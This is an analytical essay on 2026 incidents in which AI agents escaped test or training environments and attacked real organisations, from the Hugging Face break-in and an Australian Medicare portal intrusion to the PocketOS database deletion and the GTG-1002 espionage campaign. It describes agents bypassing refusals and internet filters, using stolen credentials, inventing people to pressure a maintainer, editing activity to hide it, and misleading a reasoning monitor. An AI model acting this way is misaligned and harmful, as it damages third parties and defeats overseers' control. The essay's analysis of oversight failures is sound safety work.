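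Singh also explains how capable people could watch this happen without stopping it. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd model behaviour, a security tool would detect suspicious use of a password, and an engineer would see a faulty service. Each part of the problem had its own sensible response. When OpenAI's responders repaired the package service in July, the repair seemed to justify restarting the tests, though nobody had worked out what the agents' earlier conduct meant for the tests as a whole.

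Singh compares this with the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's analysis, managers repeatedly judged technical problems tolerable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier. Singh wants a safety team that hears from both research and security staff and can refuse a restart. That seems right, and it would have been a small burden compared with what followed.

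An analysis published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 11 September also blamed human decisions rather than rogue AI, as the journalist Eoin Higgins recounts in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). According to the conservative site Townhall, the *Bulletin* reported that OpenAI's engineers recognised that the model was exploiting a weakness in the package service and chose not to intervene. That reasonably describes late June, when on-call staff saw agents misusing the service and let the run continue, but not the break-in itself. The agents got out in July through a different flaw, and OpenAI's account has no alert between 5 July and 19 July, by which time the attack was over.

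### Changing the agents, or changing the safeguards

One way to test what caused the break-in is to ask whether it would still have happened if OpenAI had made all the same mistakes with weaker agents.

Weaker agents would probably not have managed the break-in. Even these agents failed the first time they tried to reach the internet, and in both June and July they relied on previously unknown flaws. Weaker agents could still have left each other notes, because the first message board needed only login details that OpenAI had handed out. But they would have had much more trouble getting from there into another company's production systems.

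The two models in the attack allow a rough comparison because both ran with reduced safeguards. The research model did most of the original work. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did less. One reproduced another agent's attack, and Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of data. The comparison is weak evidence, though. The models are similar in scale, so persistence and training in teamwork may explain the difference better than skill does, and the research model's larger role may partly reflect how many agents OpenAI ran on each model.

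Whether the same agents would have broken in if OpenAI had made no mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake. Higgins argues that either the agents had permission to reach Hugging Face or the guardrails were inadequate. But guardrails are by definition inadequate in every escape, so this argument doesn't show whether they were unusually weak or the agents unusually strong. Whether ordinary care would have been enough to prevent the break-in is a more informative question.

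Human failure almost certainly contributed to the July 2026 break-in. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop ExploitGym, says its tests are meant to run in isolation with tightly restricted network access. According to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews, the benchmark essentially comes with its own sandbox, which companies are free to replace. Saxe thinks OpenAI should have found a way to "air gap" the tests, leaving them no connection to the outside world, although he acknowledges he doesn't know the details of its setup.

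OpenAI's response is even stronger evidence of human failure. On 20 July it initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment and blocked access to the package service, which it later removed from that environment. It could have done the same on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over the service, and this would have spared Hugging Face. Research would have suffered because some tasks need outside software, but a pause of a few weeks would have been manageable.

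Softer safeguards would have helped less reliably. If the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured with its products' software and instructions applied to the roughly 700 agents that took part, about seven would have remained. This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic, because agents drew one another in and seven might never have formed a group. But it took only one agent to find the 14 credentials. OpenAI also could not have used its full set of product safeguards in the test, because they are designed to block the hacking it wanted to measure.

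The break-in needed both capable agents and careless people, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes this view and expects the combination to produce more significant incidents. Agents are becoming more capable, but there is no particular reason to expect people to become more careful without some pressure. Precautions that were adequate for the agents of 2025 were inadequate for those of July 2026, and today's may soon be inadequate too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

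That last claim is harder to assess than the claim about July, because it depends on whether companies can train the tendency away. METR wants independent investigators to check whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Khlaaf, who disagrees with METR's investigators about nearly everything else, also wants someone to examine the training data and rewards.

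### Whether the agents only followed instructions

Woodward says the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it." This is doubtful, since the instructions ruled out other routes to the flag, and some agents attacked Hugging Face knowing that they had no authorisation. Hobbhahn told Scientific American that breaking into another firm was clearly off limits. Bogen's claim that the system did the type of thing OpenAI was testing is more careful and holds up better, but attacking a target without permission can also fit that description.

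Even if the agents followed their instructions exactly, that may not be reassuring. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, is reassured that they didn't develop an agenda of their own. In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but disagrees that they are reassuring. He and Alexander both appeal to an old thought experiment in which someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the whole world into paperclips. This AI has no malice and never departs from its objective. If it hasn't gone rogue either, then the fact that the agents didn't go rogue doesn't show that they were safe.

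The thought experiment shows that an agent can be obedient without being safe. People who give an instruction name the result they want and leave out most of what they take for granted, such as that the agent shouldn't rob anyone along the way. The more ways an agent can find to reach the result, the more of these unstated conditions it can break. The thought experiment can't show that OpenAI's agents were on their way to anything as drastic as its example, and Alexander agrees that real cases will be messier.

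In practice, a supervisor needs to predict how an agent will go about its task, or at least notice in time when it does it badly. Newport says that language models' plans are quirky and unpredictable, and that agents often ignore the route they are offered. He means this as a deflating explanation, but a system that takes unpredictable routes at great speed is hard to supervise, however intelligent it is. OpenAI admits to a related difficulty in training. Finding a hidden shortcut is often what a good agent should do, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating.

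### The word "rogue", and the charge of a publicity stunt

Some of this disagreement is only about what "rogue" means. Buckley takes the word to imply that a system has its own motives. Hobbhahn uses it for behaviour far outside what the developer intended. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, reserves it for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents in July went rogue by Hobbhahn's definition but not by Hammond's or, on the available evidence, by Buckley's.

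The more serious complaint is that the word helps the company avoid blame. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, paraphrases the message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could hinder law enforcement. If investigators begin with the model's strange behaviour, the company can present the affair as novel and baffling, which makes it seem hard to decide who is liable. The affair looks much more like an ordinary case of negligence if investigators begin with the decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

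OpenAI's language gives their argument some support. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as having "circumvented controls" and taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the company also said that the incident should never have occurred, and conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

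Still, talk of autonomous AI doesn't always help the company. The company could use it to claim that the incident was a surprise, but the better known it is that agents behave this way, the weaker that excuse for failing to prepare. Fortune notes that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years, and Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that people had warned OpenAI that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". A company can also protect itself by playing the incident down as a routine test with a minor hitch.

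*A big week for AI denialism*, published in the newsletter Platformer, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, sensibly argues that laboratories can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. Dog owners can be responsible for their dogs' behavior in much the same way.

The incident seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because it would give businesses reason not to trust OpenAI with their data. OpenAI lost control of its models, they broke into a partner's systems, the company failed to notice for days, and the police became involved. Häggström reports that Hedvig Kjellström, a robotics professor in Stockholm, suggested it might be a stunt, and that an academic computer scientist later wrote to him in defence of the idea. Platformer calls the idea "ridiculous".

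The law professor Kate Klonick makes a weaker but more credible version of the charge in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She says OpenAI did not stage the break-in, but she thinks it took advantage of it with an apology that also advertised how powerful its models are. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. This is a good reason to discount OpenAI's promotional language, but it doesn't affect the evidence from Hugging Face, which described an autonomous attacker on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible.

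### Opposite policies from the same diagnosis

People who blame the company have different views on what governments should do. Khlaaf wants compulsory regulation, with independent auditors like those that inspect aviation and nuclear power, and she objects to letting companies choose their auditors or decide what the auditors see. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, audits of containment and testing, and rules on liability. Bogen thought the rhetoric was overblown but calls state laws that let companies write their own safety plans "deeply insufficient".

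Townhall uses the *Bulletin*'s analysis to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that if engineers disabled the safeguards and let the experiment run, then AI is still a tool, and the people who used it badly are at fault. In its view, Congress should therefore ask why those people allowed the break-in to happen, and stop treating AI as an apocalyptic force that requires wider government powers.

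Blaming people settles much less about policy than either side implies. After a plane crash, a finding of pilot error can lead to a dismissal, a lawsuit, or a new training rule for every airline. Which response to choose depends on whether the people involved already had enough reason to be careful, and Townhall never really argues that they did. It asks whether those in charge will be held accountable, but doesn't say by whom.

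After the break-in, two members of Congress proposed a legal requirement for companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick argues that this addresses the wrong problem, because the models got out when "someone left the door open". But OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and agents got out through one it didn't know about. The company then took until 29 July to find and stop the last version of the model, and it has since begun building tools to halt tests across the company. A requirement that companies be able to stop their systems quickly would have been useful here, and people can support it even if they don't believe AI systems are about to rebel.

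## Intrusions by other laboratories' models, and the Australian Medicare portal

The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder to treat as one company's problem because models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also got into outside organisations' systems in 2026. British government testers caught two models misbehaving on the open internet, and OpenAI told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of these cases came close to the July break-in in scale, but in one of them an agent that had not been given a hacking task forced its way into a government website.

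### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website without permission. The agency Services Australia runs both the website and Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

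Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, which refused its request, but it found a way past the refusal. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

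The harm seems to have been slight. The Ukrainian news site BZH Life reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated statistics, with no medical histories or bank details. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. By comparison, a 2022 breach exposed personal and health data of about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

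Officials also said that the agent had contacted three other government websites, where its access was authorised and limited to public information. That description is too favourable if the three include the Institute of Health and Welfare.

The delay in reporting the breach was worse than the damage it caused. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later by emailing an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia did not look at the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

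Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had given no notice until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The complaint was fair, but his own government then took another two weeks to tell the public, and its systems had not detected the intrusion. Albanese said the official investigation would look into that too. OpenAI found the intrusion by searching its old records, and without that search Australia would probably still not know about it.

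This case is important because the agent was looking for statistics in June, so the argument that could easily be made after July, that OpenAI's agents hacked because they were told to, does not apply. It behaved rather like the agent that tried to break out of OpenAI's training environment in May because it needed files for a spreadsheet. Those who blame the company can still object that OpenAI gave an agent in training access to live government websites without its usual safeguards, but a policymaker concerned only with hacking tests would have missed this case.

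### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. The review began on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. On 27 July it tried to contact the organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

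All three incidents happened in exercises from Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities. In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
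- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public software library, where 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

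In July, Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to how the tests were set up. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It also noted, with cautious optimism, that only the newest of the three models had stopped.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the original records and changing the evidence each time. When the evidence that the internet was real was made clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's restraint also looked less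 impressive, because it kept going in most of the reruns.

The reruns reflected somewhat better on Opus 4.7. It had recognised its target as a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that attack, though they would have been a less reliable defence against Mythos 5.

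Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

The September account added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and human error played an even larger part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* describes how the model accidentally broke its own target and issued a command to quit because the task was now impossible. Anthropic's testing software ignored the command because of a fault. The model tried to quit seven more times, then began exploring and found an outside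 party's machine, which, according to its output, it took to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be true of Claude, but the Medicare case is a reason to want evidence for it, even though the agent belonged to another company.

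### One testing firm, several laboratories

Irregular also ran tests on OpenAI's models. On 29 July, it told OpenAI that one of them had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, as in Anthropic's case. OpenAI (2026) published the case on 4 August and blamed a configuration error that had left the test connected to the internet. It also said Irregular had reported related incidents involving other laboratories in the same testing environment.

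Meta's case may be one of these. In August, the company disclosed that one of its models had hacked into an outside organisation's systems during a security test. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration similar to those at other AI firms. BZH Life reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a hacking test in May, and describes this as the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's incident happened earlier, in January, but nobody knew about it then.

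Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's one all came from exercises that Irregular had built. A few configuration errors at one supplier may therefore explain a good part of the list, so the number of incidents should be treated cautiously as evidence that companies everywhere are careless. But models from at least two companies, trained separately, attacked real organisations when they were unexpectedly connected to the internet, and OpenAI's peculiar training in teamwork cannot explain this shared behaviour.

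### OpenAI's notices to third parties

On 25 September, OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity during training and testing. A week later, the figure was more than 100. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says that the higher figure covers notices sent by 26 September, so the increase doesn't reflect a week of new intrusions. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data.

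The notices cover a wide range of model activity. OpenAI started with cases where a model may have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists activity ranging from using other people's exposed credentials to "agent spam", OpenAI's name for agent posts that somebody has to clean up. OpenAI said that some of the sites belonged to governments and universities, partly because agents with research tasks often turn to authoritative sources.

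Three of the organisations affected were American federal bodies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, quotes the *New York Times* on what happened at each. Agents tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website, used credentials they had found online to pull data from the Census Bureau, and posted the Securities and Exchange Commission's public data on an online forum. Mowshowitz calls the forum posting "nothing", which seems right. The Census Bureau case is more serious because the agents used credentials that weren't theirs.

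OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether to disclose the intrusion. Mowshowitz relays Mackenzie Arnold's objection that rules for reporting other kinds of incident don't work this way, partly because a company can pressure the victim to keep quiet. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so. But victims have their own reasons to stay silent, since few organisations want to announce that software got into their systems while searching for a statistic.

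OpenAI's own classification also affected what it disclosed. In June, agents working on a web research task took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. Outside researchers at the Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 of their posts. When the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent responded by creating a backup page whose title began with "ZZZ", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, and didn't disclose it. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had made it public. By contrast, OpenAI classed the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of recognising its own role.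 The distinction may be useful inside the company, but it would mean little to the wiki's administrator.

Another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after the company had spent two months strengthening its controls. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the agent got past an internet filter during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded much faster this time, stopping the run, pausing the model, and disclosing the escape within five days.

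### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

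The rate varied widely between models. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds (about 21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

These rates apply only to unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and, like OpenAI in July, had switched off the classifiers against dangerous hacking requests. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's July test were impossible too. Impossible tasks may have contributed to the misbehavior, but they can't fully explain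 it, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

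Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol took two milder actions. It used access that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, and it set up accounts and a server on the public internet to try to get into the simulated network. The server didn't work as intended.

Anthropic says Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence in the company's own four incidents. But its assessment leaves out AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 did both. Anthropic plans to assess that test separately. Until then, its reassurance has limited value.

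The 8.2% isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave, even under AISI's conditions. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Later agents built on what it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or exactly when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

### How long it took anyone to notice

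The table shows the number of days from each event to its discovery and to its public disclosure. Where the exact date of an event or discovery isn't public, the table gives a range or a limit.

| Setting | Target | Who noticed | Days to detection | Days to disclosure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic hacking test, January | One outside party | Anthropic, after its first review had missed it | 182–242 | 221–251 | Administrator access; one person's information read |
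| Anthropic hacking tests, April onwards | Three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | 85–114 for the earliest | 91–120 for the earliest | Credentials and data taken; records deleted; 15 systems ran malicious code |
| Google hacking test, May | Three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI web research task, June | German wiki | The wiki's administrator | Unclear | At least 77 | About 18,000 unwanted posts |
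| OpenAI training, June | Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 54 at most | 97 | Non-public files read; no sign of access to patient records |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | One website | Irregular | Unclear | 6 days after Irregular told OpenAI | Access to the site and its data |
| AISI hacking test, July | Open-source project and other outsiders | AISI's security monitoring | 3 at most | 7–10 | None found |
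| Meta security test, disclosed in August | One organisation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI training, September | Outside chatbot | OpenAI | 5 at most | 5 | None reported |

Incidents were detected much sooner when somebody was monitoring the systems at the time. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert within three days, and Hugging Face caught its intruders about two days after they entered its production systems. Anthropic took months to find its incidents, and OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach, because each discovery depended on a search of old records. The September escape suggests that OpenAI now monitors more closely, although one case is weak evidence.

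Most of the victims noticed nothing. The exceptions include Hugging Face, a wiki administrator who was tidying up pages, and a software maintainer who read some code carefully before accepting it. Services Australia has a round-the-clock operations centre, but it learned what had happened from an email.

These cases give little support to the claim that such incidents are contained. An agent reached outside parties in every case in the table, so none was contained in the strict sense. AISI stresses, correctly, that none of its agents escaped the sandbox, but they had an open internet connection and could present fake identities to the software maintainer without escaping.

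AISI has the best claim to have stopped its agents, because it ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert, although by then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. In Anthropic's case, the software library's own security systems removed the malicious code, one model stopped itself, and another ran out of budget. Anthropic has since built monitors that can block dangerous actions as they happen, and says they reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

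The claim holds up best on harm, which was fairly small in every case with a detailed account. But it still rests largely on the companies' own reports, which can change. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. AISI, which had less reason to exaggerate than most, warned that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

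### Why the count is unreliable

Most of these disclosures came between late July and early October, but many of the events were older. Companies started looking after Hugging Face caught its intruders, and they found incidents going back to January. If Hugging Face had been less alert, several of the cases in the table might still be unknown. Agents may have been getting worse, but the rise in disclosures isn't much evidence of that, because people were also searching harder.

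Heavier scrutiny can also inflate the count of incidents. In its notices, OpenAI lists intrusions alongside unwanted posts on a wiki. Mowshowitz cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents between them, but those not yet examined may turn out to be nothing.

The errors in the other direction are probably larger. A laboratory that has never searched its records has nothing to report, so it looks safer than Anthropic, which says it has searched about 481 million transcripts. Companies that do search can still miss incidents. In its first review, Anthropic overlooked a set of tests that turned out to have internet access, and in the wider search it relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged. Companies also decide what counts as a security incident. OpenAI didn't count the wiki as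 one, and it leaves victims to publicize other incidents.

Outside testers are a partial remedy. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes how AISI and Irregular each reported incidents on 4 August. AISI was more open about its own mistakes than most companies are in their reports. But outsiders can test only the models that companies give them. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The day after that report appeared, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

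Nobody can calculate a general rate of misbehaviour from these figures. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones and gave every agent an internet connection, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, in runs where a connection was merely possible. People can therefore play the problem down or up by choosing which figure to quote. Neither is much use for estimating how often an agent doing ordinary research on the open internet, as the Medicare agent was, would misbehave.

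## Agents in ordinary use: errors, misuse and how much people supervise

Most of the agents that got into other organisations' systems in 2026 were in training or under test, often without the safeguards that paying customers get. Agents that customers use also cause damage, but usually by deleting things.

In the best-known example, a Replit coding agent wiped a company's live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. A case from April 2026 is better evidence because the victim and the hosting company both published detailed accounts.

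### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one those firms depend on. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. To do this it took an access token from an unrelated file and sent a single command, and the deletion, which nobody had asked for, took nine seconds.

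The agent's access let it delete the storage volume, but nobody could read its instructions as allowing that. Under the instructions Crane quotes, it was never to guess, and never to run destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Crane says the agent violated every safety rule it had, which is slightly too strong, since deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

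But its access allowed nearly everything. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data. He says Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed. He concedes, however, that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick when creating one, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

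Afterwards, Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and listed the principles it had violated. Crane treats this as a confession, but an agent's explanation may not match what caused its action.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The lasting loss was small, but several small businesses that had never used the agent had to do emergency work because of it.

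A person had made nearly the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer wrote that they had tried to fix a conflict between two storage volumes by deleting one, but deleted the one with the production data. They had used the same command as the agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that this command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the company's website.

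Railway extended the recovery period to cover the command in the week that Crane's story spread. This change would have helped both customers, and it isn't specific to AI. Neither are most of Crane's demands: tokens with narrow powers, backups stored away from the original, and published promises about recovery. Only his demand for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself deals specifically with agents.

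### Whether a better model would have avoided it

Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model on the market, so that nobody could tell him he should have bought a better one. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested how often current models make mistakes of this kind. The group, at Texas A&M University, collected reports of agent incidents and rebuilt 96 of them offline. Each rebuild normally came with a control that was the same except for the hazard which the report blamed. With *h* for the harm and *H* for the hazard, the effect of the hazard on a model *M* is

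$$\tau_M=\Pr[h\mid do(H)]-\Pr[h\mid do(\neg H)]$$

where "do" means that the experimenters put the hazard in or took it out themselves. In the Replit rebuild, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database. An agent that ran those tests to check its work, which is a sensible thing to do, wiped 1,206 records. Five current models did so in about half of the sessions. In the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, every record survived.

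Across all the rebuilds, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. On a subset of 63 rebuilds, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused it in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. Better models seem to help, but 12% is still a lot if the harm is the loss of a company's records.

The direction of the paper's result is much more trustworthy than any single percentage. The paper reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its rebuilds, but the five current models did so in only 57 of 108. The other reproductions came from older or weaker models, or from rebuilds that the group had revised after the first attempt failed. AI systems did most of the building and reviewing, and when another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed on only six.

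When a message named the hazard and its consequence, the harm rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 2% in the scenarios chosen for that test. When a note of the same length left out the hazard, rates stayed between 83% and 98%. This suggests that many of these agents lacked information and would have behaved well with it. But someone has to know about a hazard to warn an agent about it, and Crane didn't know what his token could do.

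### What people decided in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Agents also do damage because their users want them to. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. A "handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

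People chose the targets and got round Claude's training against harmful work by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into pieces that looked innocent on their own. The agents then scanned each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them. A person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, the agents collected passwords and tried them on other systems, and a person authorised access to the most sensitive ones. The agents sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and a person approved what left the victim's network.

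Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It infers this partly from the pace, which peaked at several operations per second, far faster than anyone could type. The pace is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighed a decision against a command. In one of its examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore about 4%, though humans made all the decisions about whom to attack.

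Outside experts had doubts too. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much compliance from models that frustrate everyone else. Such doubts are hard to settle because the report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its model seeming formidable, but it volunteered that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public, so the spies had to check everything.

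The report calls this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", although it also says that people approved each escalation. The agents still did a great deal on their own between those approvals. The campaign shows that autonomy and misuse are separate matters. The PocketOS agent did something its owner would have forbidden, whereas the agents in the espionage campaign did what their users wanted. A safeguard that only keeps an agent faithful to its user would have made the espionage more effective.

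Espionage of this kind was already illegal, and the people responsible are probably beyond the reach of the victims' courts. But Anthropic could see the operation and shut it down by banning accounts over ten days, and it notified those affected. For policymakers, GTG-1002 therefore mostly raises the question of what AI companies must look for among their customers and whom they must tell.

### How closely people watch

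A person approved each major step of the espionage campaign, and nobody approved the deletion at PocketOS. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of what is normal. The study, published in February, took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude then classified each one:

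- 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.
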